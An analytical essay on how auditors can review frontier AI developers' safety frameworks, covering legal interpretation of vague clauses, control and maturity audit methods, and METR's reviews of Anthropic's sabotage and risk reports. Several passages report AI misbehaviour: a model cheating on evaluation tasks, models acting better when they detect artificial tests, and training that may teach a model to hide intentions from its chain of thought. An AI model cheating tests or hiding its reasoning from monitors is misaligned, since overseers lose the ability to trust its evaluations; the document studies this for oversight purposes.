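The reply is stronger in Europe, where tiers must be measurable and so cannot be defined by adjectives alone. Michigan's bill lies in between. It would require developers to describe in detail their thresholds, any justification for them and a stated consequence, but would not require the thresholds to be measurable. How well minimum content requirements work therefore depends on whether the law specifies the form of a commitment as well as its subject.

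Even a good minimum leaves developers with a reason to do no more than it requires. SB 53's duty to justify changes strengthens that reason, presumably against its drafters' intent. A company that later needs to loosen a precise threshold must publish a justification, which critics will attack. If its framework had been vague from the start, it could have changed its practice without changing the text, and so without having to justify anything.

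## How a reviewer turns vague wording into criteria that can be tested

From January 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether developers complied with frameworks that use vague words like "sufficiently", and they can't have the text redrafted first. They will have to choose a reading of each clause, turn it into something they can observe, and then reach a verdict. Choices at any of these steps can change the result, so auditors need to record them as carefully as the evidence.

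### Choosing a reading

A reviewer would naturally start with a clause's ordinary meaning, which is what an informed reader would take it to mean from the published framework, including its structure, earlier versions and apparent purpose. If more than one reading is still possible, the reviewer can adopt the developer's own or the one least favourable to the developer. Lawyers have long used both approaches, in different fields.

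American courts have often let a government agency decide what its own unclear regulations mean. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the conditions for this in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits in 1982 and was turned down. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted his claim after he reopened it in 2006, but refused to backdate the payments. Backdating depended on whether he had produced "relevant" service records that the department had not considered. The department took "relevant" to mean relevant to its reason for the original refusal, while Kisor took it to mean relevant to his claim as a whole. An appeals court found neither reading unreasonable and accepted the department's because the department had written the rule.

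The Supreme Court kept the practice of deferring to agencies, but sent the case back because the appeals court had declared the rule ambiguous too quickly. Under Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, a court should defer only if:

1. the rule is still ambiguous after the court has studied its text, structure, history and purpose;
2. the agency's reading is reasonable;
3. the reading is the agency's official position, not a passing remark by one of its staff;
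4. the question draws on the agency's expertise;
5. the reading reflects "fair and considered judgment", so it is neither an excuse for past conduct nor an unfair surprise to people who relied on a different understanding.

OpenAI would have struggled to meet these conditions in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its reading was official, since it appeared in the system card. But the framework's structure favoured the critics, so a court might never have reached the question of deference. Deciding whether a phrase in one column of a table limits the next column takes no special knowledge of AI. OpenAI also announced its reading only when it released the model, so the reading could look like an excuse.

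The reasons for deferring to agencies apply only partly to developers. Kagan argued, in a part of the opinion that three other justices joined, that the agency that wrote a rule often knows what it was meant to cover, and that applying the rule to a new case can require technical and policy judgment. Both points hold for a developer, which usually knows more about its models than a reviewer does. But courts also defer because they presume that Congress, which gave the agency its powers, would want the agency to settle such questions. Congress gave no such powers to a developer that writes a voluntary policy. Kagan also argued that agencies answer to voters through the president, which developers don't.

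A reviewer who readily defers to a developer's interpretation could also encourage vague drafting, even if courts that deferred to agencies did not. Critics of judicial deference, including Justice Antonin Scalia, worried that agencies would write vague rules so that they could later interpret them as they pleased. Kagan replied that nobody had found a real example. Agencies want people to follow their rules, regulated companies press for precision, and a vague rule may lose in court or give a later administration room to reinterpret it. These pressures are weaker for a developer, because it is both the regulator and the regulated company, and it may welcome the chance to reinterpret its rules later.

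When the conditions for deference are not met, the Supreme Court gives an agency's reading only as much weight as its "power to persuade" warrants. That seems the right standard for a developer's reading too. A reviewer should give a good deal of weight to a reasoned, dated explanation of a technical term, but little to a bare statement of what the company meant.

In contract law, ambiguous wording is read against the party that drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem* that a court might also apply under SB 53. Leib and Thel (2016) discuss the rule in connection with standard-form consumer contracts, which a company writes and its customers can only accept or reject. In a 1996 case quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Contra proferentem*, the British judge Lord Mustill reasoned that whoever proposes the wording has presumably looked after their own interests, so if it is doubtful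 whether the words give them a benefit, they probably don't. By the same reasoning, a developer that wanted to be excused from a safeguard in certain cases would presumably have written that exception into its framework.

A reviewer should also keep the contract rule's limits. In American government contracts, the rule protects a contractor who "actually and reasonably" read the specifications a certain way, according to a 1947 decision quoted in Ward & Berry's *Contract Interpretation*. Critics of a developer should likewise be able to point to someone who understood the clause their way before the dispute began. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the commentary from April 2025 nearly meets this test, but its author thought the safeguards were only "probably" required.

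The rule also helps less with vague words than with ambiguous ones. The reading of "sufficiently minimize" least favorable to the drafter would allow no risk at all, which nobody could have intended. The reviewer therefore has to keep to reasonable readings, and someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable.

Courts don't apply the rule consistently. Some use it only as a last resort, others apply it early, and the parties to a contract can exclude it with a simple clause. Last resort seems better for a reviewer, because a clumsy sentence shouldn't be read against a developer when the rest of its framework makes the meaning clear. A sensible order is to start with the ordinary meaning, then consider the developer's reading if the company recorded it before the decision and gave reasons, and read the clause against the developer only if doubt remains. If two readings remain plausible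 and lead to different verdicts, the report should give both.

### Three ways to make a commitment observable

A reviewer still has to turn an interpretation into something they can check. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They wrote the paper because practical guidance on such reviews did not seem to exist.

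The method that takes the least work is to grade the commitments as written. The reviewer marks each one as a pass or a fail, or uses a scale with a middle grade for partial compliance. Readers can easily match the results to the published text, and nobody has to write anything in advance. But a grade for a vague commitment depends heavily on who is grading, and it gives the developer little idea of what to fix.

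Homewood and colleagues mention another, less common scale, on which reviewers report how confident they are that the company complied. This scale could easily mislead because it doesn't distinguish missing evidence from vague wording. A reviewer might be 60% confident because half the records were missing, or because the records were complete but "robust" could be interpreted in more than one way.

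The reviewer can also use controls, which are specific, testable policies, processes or technical measures. The developer, or a firm it hires, first states the outcome the commitment requires. It then identifies controls that already support this outcome or designs new ones, and puts them into practice before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection. Financial auditors and security certifiers already work this way, so reviewers have plenty of experience to draw on.

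Homewood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented set of controls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The controls are meant to ensure that the safety case "remains accurate after the deployment of the model", and the reviewer marks each one as implemented or not.

| Mock control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Two team members monitor the safety case | Whether they have time to do it |
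| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Whether incidents reach the monitors |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Whether anyone looks for evidence against the safety case |
| The company reviews its threat model every quarter | What happens between reviews |
| The team meets about the safety case after each release | Whether the meeting changes anything |

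These controls are much easier to check than "remains accurate", but a company could implement all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, because none of them requires anyone to correct it. If users found a way around the model's filters in the second week after release, the monitors could record it and the team could discuss it without anyone correcting the safety case's claim that the filters work. The example is only a sketch, and adding a deadline for corrections would close this gap. Still, it shows how a control framework can fail when people begin to treat the list of controls as the commitment itself.

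Another weakness is that sampling can miss faults. If one of the five controls isn't working and the reviewer tests two at random, the reviewer has only a 40% chance of finding the fault. Control frameworks are also expensive to write, and Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid ones could make it harder for a company to respond to new risks.

The third approach is to grade how well developed a company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues adapt a general scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors for a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds.

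| Level | What the company's forecasting looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | A described process on a regular cycle, with some influence on management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | A fully described process, carried out consistently; forecasts consider emergent capabilities and fully inform decisions on preparedness |
| 4. Sustained | Regular outside feedback, measures of accuracy, and updates when new information arrives |
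| 5. Optimized | Consistently excellent accuracy that a reviewer can recalculate, and regular review of the methods |

The company chooses a target level, often level 3, and complies with the commitment if it reaches that level. This works for complex activities that are hard to break into yes-or-no questions, and it shows the company how to improve. But it takes a lot of work to set up, and it suits lasting processes better than problems that need fixing only once. The level descriptions also contain vague words. Two reviewers could disagree about whether forecasts have "some" influence on decisions or "fully" inform them, and therefore about whether the company is at level 2 or level 3.

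Even the numbers at level 5 may mean little. One measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a company gave an 80% chance to each of two threshold crossings, and only one happened. Its score is (0.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.34, where lower is better. Answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25, but two forecasts are far too few to tell whether the company is worse at forecasting than someone who always answers 50%. Models cross thresholds so rarely that it could take years to collect enough cases.

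Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company on a tight budget could begin with the plain text, and that more ambitious companies should use a light or detailed set of controls. They think maturity scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, since the company would have to define several levels and compliance requires only one. That seems right for most commitments. A maturity scale is more useful in an adequacy review, which also assesses the quality of the process.

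### Four possible verdicts

Homewood and colleagues' middle scale lets a reviewer find a company compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. They add elsewhere that reviewers might report that they lack the information to determine compliance. "Cannot determine" should be a regular fourth verdict, and missing information is not the only reason to use it.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, applies when accountants check something other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. Under this standard, they should normally take on such work only if they have suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks with five characteristics. The invented examples below apply these characteristics to a promise of sufficient safeguards.

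| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers make decisions | The safeguards report is at least 30 pages long |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing that could change those decisions | The filters block 99% of test requests, with no check on stolen weights |
| Reliability | Different reviewers reach reasonably consistent results | The filters are "robust" |
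| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | A limit of six jailbreaks, chosen after the testers found six |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | A score of at least 7 on an unexplained internal index |

Under the standard, "vague descriptions of expectations" are not suitable criteria, and without suitable criteria any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one person might measure by the complaints a company resolves and another by how many customers buy again within three months. Either measure could be reasonable, but readers learn very little from a report that only calls customers "satisfied".

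If the criteria are unsuitable and the client can't fix them, the accountant must decline the job unless the law requires the review. An accountant who discovers the problem partway through should consider withdrawing. One who stays on must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or no conclusion. Switching to a limited review doesn't solve the problem, because the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for a thorough review are equally unsuitable for a limited one. The accountant may review only the parts that have suitable criteria, with a warning that the report doesn't cover the rest.

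These rules bind only practitioners who claim to follow the standard, but the reasoning behind them applies to any reviewer. Without the "not determinable" option, a reviewer has to interpret an unclear sentence in one side's favor, and readers would mistake the result for a finding about conduct.

A reviewer who reaches a verdict of "not determinable" should say why. If the wording is too vague, the developer needs to rewrite or explain the clause, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list such clauses at the end of the review. If evidence is missing, the reviewer should say what was missing and whether the developer refused to provide it. Otherwise, a developer could withhold damaging records and receive a harmless-looking "not determinable" instead of a finding of non-compliance.

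"Partly compliant" suits a commitment with several parts when the company has fulfilled only some of them, such as when it promised to test a model and publish the results but only tested it. Reviewers should not use this rating when they are unsure whether the company complied.

### One clause, four verdicts

OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a capability threshold. In this example, an invented company has copied that clause into its own framework. The other details are invented too.

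| Date | Invented event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The company's safety committee approves an internal memo stating that "likely" means a probability of at least 80% |
| 1 February | Forecasters give a new model a 35% chance of crossing the cybersecurity threshold |
| 1 March | They raise the estimate to 60% |
| 1 April | They raise it to 85% |
| 6 April | Engineers start work on safeguards |
| 10 June | The company releases the model with safeguards in place |

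In the ordinary sense of "likely", the 85% forecast qualifies and the 35% forecast doesn't. People disagree about the 60% forecast because some call anything above 50% likely and others require a higher probability.

On the company's reading, the duty began on 1 April and the engineers started five days later. This reading meets most of the conditions in *Kisor*. The committee adopted it officially, before the forecasts existed, and the company has expertise in deciding how early to commit engineers. But the company never published the memo, so outsiders who took "likely" to mean "more likely than not" could fairly say the reading surprised them. If the reviewer reads the clause against the company, a 60% forecast is enough, the duty began on 1 March, and the engineers started 36 days late. The reviewer can't also count the 35% forecast, because no reasonable reader would call that likely.

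To grade the text as it stands, the reviewer simply compares these dates with the clause. To use controls, the reviewer tests a short list that the company drew up:

- The forecasters update their estimate every month.
- A manager outside the product team signs each forecast.
- Engineers start work within seven days of a forecast that reaches the trigger, which the company set at 80%.

The company kept to its monthly schedule and the engineers started in time, but nobody signed the March forecast, so the company is partly compliant. If the trigger were anything above 50%, the engineers would also have missed their deadline. The verdict should then be non-compliant, whatever the other controls show, because the control for that deadline covers what the clause promises.

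The reviewer rates the company's forecasting on the maturity scale described earlier, with level 3 as the target. The company has a documented monthly process, and its forecasts affected at least one decision. But the forecasters never considered emergent capabilities, and managers planned the launch without consulting them. The reviewer therefore places the company at level 2.

| Method | No figure settled for "likely" | At least 80% (company's reading) | Above 50% (read against the company) |
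|---|---|---|---|
| Text as it stands | Not determinable | Compliant | Non-compliant |
| Controls | Not determinable | Partly compliant | Non-compliant |
| Maturity scale | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |

All four verdicts are based on the same events. The maturity rating stays the same throughout because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "likely". For the same reason, readers can't use it to determine whether the company kept its promise. The rating would still have been level 2 if the company's engineers had started in February.

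A reviewer could avoid much of the difficulty by reporting the facts along with the verdict. With a sentence such as "Work began 36 days after the forecast passed 50% and five days after it passed 80%," readers can apply whichever interpretation they find convincing.

### When the developer writes the controls

The invented company settled the hardest question, what "likely" means, when it wrote 80% into its control before the review. The reviewer could have tested every control properly without asking whether 80% was a fair reading. Homewood and colleagues would let the developer or a firm it hires write the controls, so critics can object that the developer has just interpreted its own duty again, in a document that fewer people will read. Building the list from controls already in place makes this worse, because the company may then define its duty as whatever it already does.

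A written control is still an improvement. It has a date and a definite meaning, so the company can't quietly adopt a looser reading once it sees the results. Outsiders who learn of the 80% figure can also dispute it, which is much easier than disputing an unrecorded judgment.

These advantages depend on the reviewer checking whether the controls match the clause, as well as whether the company follows them. The IAASB's standard places a similar duty on accountants, who must determine for themselves whether the criteria are suitable, even when somebody else wrote them. Criteria set by law, or by recognised expert bodies that follow an open process, are presumed suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria designed for a single review get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report.

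A reviewer can check the controls by looking for a way to satisfy all of them while breaking the promise. The mock controls for the safety case fail this check, because a company could pass all five and never correct a false claim. The reviewer should also look for ways a company could keep the promise and still fail a control. The missing signature on the March forecast in the invented example is arguably such a case, since the clause never required a signature.

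The reviewer could write the controls instead, but the developer could then object that it never promised to meet them. A firm that tested controls it had designed would also be checking its own work, which accountants treat as a threat to objectivity. The IAASB's guidance suggests a better arrangement, which is to involve the people who will use the report. The IAASB considers a review more likely to serve a rational purpose if these users helped choose the criteria. It would also like them, or whoever commissioned the review, to acknowledge that purpose-built criteria suit their needs.

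For a safety framework, those users include governments, customers, employees and the wider public. A developer could publish its draft controls for comment before the review and hold back only details that would help an attacker. An 80% trigger for starting work on safeguards would help an attacker very little, so the developer would have no good security reason to keep it secret.

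## How a reviewer tests the developer's judgment

The hypothetical company in the last example required engineers to start work on safeguards once forecasters gave a model an 80% chance of crossing a threshold. A reviewer can check whether the engineers started on time, but that doesn't show whether the forecasters were right. If the real chance had been above 80% since February, the company would have followed its rule and still started two months late. A reviewer therefore also needs a way to check the forecasters' judgment.

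### Three tests from financial auditing

Financial auditors often face this problem because company accounts contain many estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million, and its managers expect never to collect $4 million of it. Nobody can look up the correct figure at year-end. Two auditing standards, the IAASB's ISA 540 (Revised) and the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 2501, give auditors three ways to test such an estimate, which they can use alone or together.

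- **Process test.** The auditor examines the managers' method, data and assumptions, and may find that they took their loss rates from an unusually good year.
- **Independent estimate.** The auditor works out a separate figure or range. If the evidence supports losses of $6 million to $9 million, the managers' $4 million is too low.
- **Later events.** The auditor looks at what happened after the year ended, such as which customers paid in January and February.

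A reviewer needs to be careful when judging an estimate by later events. If a customer goes bankrupt in January because it was already insolvent in December, the December estimate was wrong, even if nobody knew. If the customer went bankrupt because its factory burned down in January, the estimate may have been fine. ISA 540 also has auditors review earlier years' estimates, but the purpose isn't to fault judgments that were appropriate given the information available at the time.

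All three tests carry over to safety frameworks, although each needs different records.

| Test | For a threshold verdict | For a safeguard verdict | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Did the developer settle what the threshold meant before it saw the scores? | Did it consider how many attackers to expect and how much harm one could do? | Dated interpretation, raw results, alternatives considered, dissent, sign-off |
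| Independent estimate | Do other tests, or greater effort to draw out the model's abilities, give the same answer? | Can the reviewer's own attackers get past the filters? | The developer's test conditions and verdict, along with access to the model |
| Later events | Have users shown the model doing something the developer had ruled out? | Has anyone defeated the safeguards since release? | A dated verdict with its level of confidence, and incident logs |

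The process test needs the most paperwork. A record of dissent lets the reviewer see whether anyone answered the objections. The sign-off should identify who accepted the verdict and what they had read, since an executive who saw a one-page summary may not have known there were objections.

The alternatives matter because a developer can make a series of defensible choices that all lean the same way. Suppose a risk estimate depends on four assumptions, and choosing the more lenient end of the reasonable range for any one of them lowers the estimate by 30%. Doing so for all four would reduce the estimate to about 24% (0.7⁴) of what it would have been. Under ISA 540, auditors must look for this pattern, because judgments that are individually reasonable can still indicate bias.

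### Confirming an assessment or testing its claims another way

The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders examine the developer's own assessment of its model, from robustness, in which they test the developer's claims with methods they choose themselves. The Forum also describes outside assessors who supply extra staff or expertise, but they mainly help produce the assessment.

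An assessor can confirm the developer's judgment in three ways. The first is to repeat the developer's tests, which is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. The second is to review the test design and ask, for example, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. The third is to follow the argument from the evidence to the decision, looking for flaws such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

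These forms of review catch different mistakes. Repeating a badly designed test reproduces its misleading result. A design review can find the bad design but may miss a bug in the software that ran the test. A review of the argument depends on documents that describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

A reviewer making an independent estimate doesn't have to start from the developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the organisation's own pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessments like this can reveal dangers the developer never considered, but they are less useful for checking whether the developer applied its framework properly.

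Vague thresholds make it hard to compare a reviewer's estimate with the developer's. If a reviewer finds that a model gives "meaningful" help with weapons and the developer disagrees, one of them may have elicited more ability from the model, or they may have measured the same ability but interpreted "meaningful" differently. The reviewer should publish its interpretation of the threshold along with its result so that readers can tell which happened.

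The Forum's three functions do not include comparison with later events. This omission is significant because METR relied on later events in two of its reviews of Anthropic.

### METR's pilot review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. Anthropic (2025) described the report as a pilot that was not "load-bearing", because the company had already determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold at which its policy requires such an argument. Anthropic asked its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to review the report.

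METR began its review on 20 August and covered the version of the report it received on 26 October, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence that had convinced the company Opus 4 was below the threshold.

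METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, which would make the test scores misleading.

On the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure is a problem because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

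To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up Opus 4's training.

METR rated each major claim in the report separately on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. A reviewer can therefore agree with a claim and still report that the argument for it is poor. METR also graded individual problems by their effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one adds meaningful uncertainty but doesn't change it, and a critical one probably changes it.

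METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its published review listed nine minor and three significant issues. An earlier draft had listed seventeen minor and six significant ones, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic revised the report in response to that draft.

Some of the remaining issues were about vague wording. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but didn't specify how complex. METR suggested stating how long a task would have to be before the model could no longer complete it while hiding its reasoning, so that others could test the claim and possibly refute it. METR also considered a related issue significant: Anthropic had rated the complexity of certain kinds of sabotage without explaining the basis for its ratings.

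### Two versions of the Claude Opus 4.6 review

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR also reviewed the 3 March revision. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, because that review covers the report as METR first received it.

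Between its two reviews, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues because Anthropic had revised its report in response to criticism. One of the significant issues was the lack of a clear statement of which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally one that tests could refute. METR no longer lists this as a separate issue, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still criticizes a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do.

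METR read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions about the report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreements were about two parts of the evidence.

METR's first concern was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough. If a model can tell that a scenario is artificial, it may behave better there than in real use. METR listed several known kinds of misbehaviour, including cheating on METR's own tasks. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR worried that similar behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

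Anthropic also never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a criterion, the company could describe almost any result as compatible with its conclusion. METR treated this as a minor issue, but it is important for a reviewer of vague commitments because the developer can decide what the evidence means after seeing it.

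METR's second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence on the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not think would reliably detect dangerous new abilities.

The review also uncovered a mistake that probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a side task during ordinary work. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated this ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered mistakes.

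METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

### The staff survey

The survey was even more important in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. It started from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers at Anthropic, and so could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, and concluded that the model was not close to automating those either.

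Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer useful because its models had reached the top of the scale, so the company relied mainly on the survey. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, assuming modest improvements to its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

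In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. In May, after learning more about the follow-up, it found that one of them had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

This correction matters less than the ambiguity of the fifteen answers. The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who believed the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who believed it was 45%. Even if all sixteen had ticked it, Anthropic could not have told from this question whether its staff thought the risk was very low or close to 50%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

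The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see what Anthropic expected. METR considered these minor issues, along with the small sample and the way Anthropic had followed up.

Following up only with people who gave one of the answers can bias a survey, even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 20 employees answer a similar question. Five believe the model could do the job and 15 believe it could not, but one in five people in each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The survey then has seven positive answers, four from believers and three from doubters. If the company contacts those seven and corrects the three mistakes, it will report four positive answers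 instead of the true five, because it never contacts the believer who ticked "unlikely". To avoid this, the company would have to contact everyone, or a random selection from both groups.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five respondents, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It was more concerned that they might be wrong. Its own experiments on software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and it doubted that the respondents could estimate the upper limit of what a model could do when they hadn't used it much.

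### A plausible conclusion with weak support

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically before then if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's later 2x threshold covers this kind of acceleration, but the February argument did not. Second, Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted reasons and evidence.

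Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic privately sent more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, but METR still thought this was not enough. METR agreed because of the results of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

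The February verdict failed the process test but passed the other two auditing tests, as METR's ratings show. METR agreed with the overall claim about risk but marked the reasoning as having significant issues. It graded no issue "critical", but noted that it might have done so if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied more.

The lack of reports is good evidence that a model can't automate a whole field of research, because people would probably notice and talk about one that could. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has this ability, and an 80% chance that users would reveal it within a few months if it did. If nobody reports anything in that time, the probability that the model has the ability falls to (0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

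The same silence is much weaker evidence against secret sabotage. If users would reveal sabotage only 5% of the time, a reviewer who put its probability at 10% should lower that only to about 9.5%. METR's use of later events was therefore more convincing in May than in March, when the question was partly whether a model might be hiding something.

METR's criticism of the method matters even if Anthropic's verdict was correct, because Anthropic would presumably use a similar method for its next model. If the real chance of automation rose to 40% and every employee estimated it perfectly, they would all still tick "unlikely" in a survey like February's, and the company could again report that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

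### How Anthropic responded

METR again published two versions of its review, and METR (2026) recommends the original. The updated version reflects changes METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to clarify that one person had never directly answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. These changes would make the report describe the survey more accurately, but would not make the survey better evidence. A new survey with better questions would take longer than correcting a sentence, which a developer can do within days, and might produce an unwelcome result.

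In April, Anthropic corrected a different document, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, three days after publishing it. The changelog clarifies that testers had attacked one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the full system. A reviewer could find this kind of overstatement by comparing each claim with the record of the test behind it.

In August, Anthropic's second Risk Report revised the company's February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also noted. Anthropic changed the rating because filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked on one route into its models for eleven months.

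The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people who worked for outside vendors or otherwise had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges without the bioweapon filters. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

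Anthropic searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic was right to change the rating, even though apparently no harm had occurred. The company had estimated the risk on the assumption that its filters covered traffic that they did not cover, and that gap already existed in February. A reviewer who looked only for actual harm would have found none and might have confirmed the original rating.

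Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but for a different reason. It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and added that its own arguments "likely still support" the very low rating. It gave more weight to its uncertainty than to its formal argument. That seems sensible after a series of surprises, but it makes the rating harder to check because readers cannot derive it from the argument.

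### Later reviews

For the August report, Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes reviewing a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail because it lacked time.

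The model's review cannot replace an outside one, because the model is a product of the company under review. But the review did reveal that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers could not have learned this from the rating alone. An outside reviewer could use a record of that disagreement to find out which arguments the losing side made and whether anyone answered them.

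In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points but doesn't change its conclusions. A reviewer can check for this by asking how each limitation the developer admits affected the verdict. If none had any effect, the developer should explain why.

Anthropic's later verdict on biological and chemical weapons drew much the same criticism as the automation section. The company had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to create novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), which used only public evidence, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed this threshold. But it objected that Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

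The review also questioned one of the automated tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the AI model had a limit of one million tokens (the units of text it processes). The review estimated that people had two to ten times more resources. If so, a low score might reflect the token limit as much as a lack of ability. Anthropic could settle this by repeating the test with higher token limits and publishing how the score changed.

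The reviewers could not see the private evidence, so they could show only that the published case was weak. They called for an outside assessor who could see all the data behind the verdict and get answers to follow-up questions. They cited a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of this approach.

### Compliance reviews and self-reported gaps

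METR's reviews are mostly adequacy reviews. Anthropic and G42 have also promised regular outside compliance reviews. Even a review limited to procedures can help test judgment if the reviewer checks that the developer kept the records and that their dates make sense.

Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had checked its own compliance and had fallen short of its policy's full requirements in four ways. Two were the three-day delay and the replaced placeholder tasks, which it attributed partly to ambiguous wording. The other two were weaknesses in its tests. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and taking the best. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the policy's safety buffer, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

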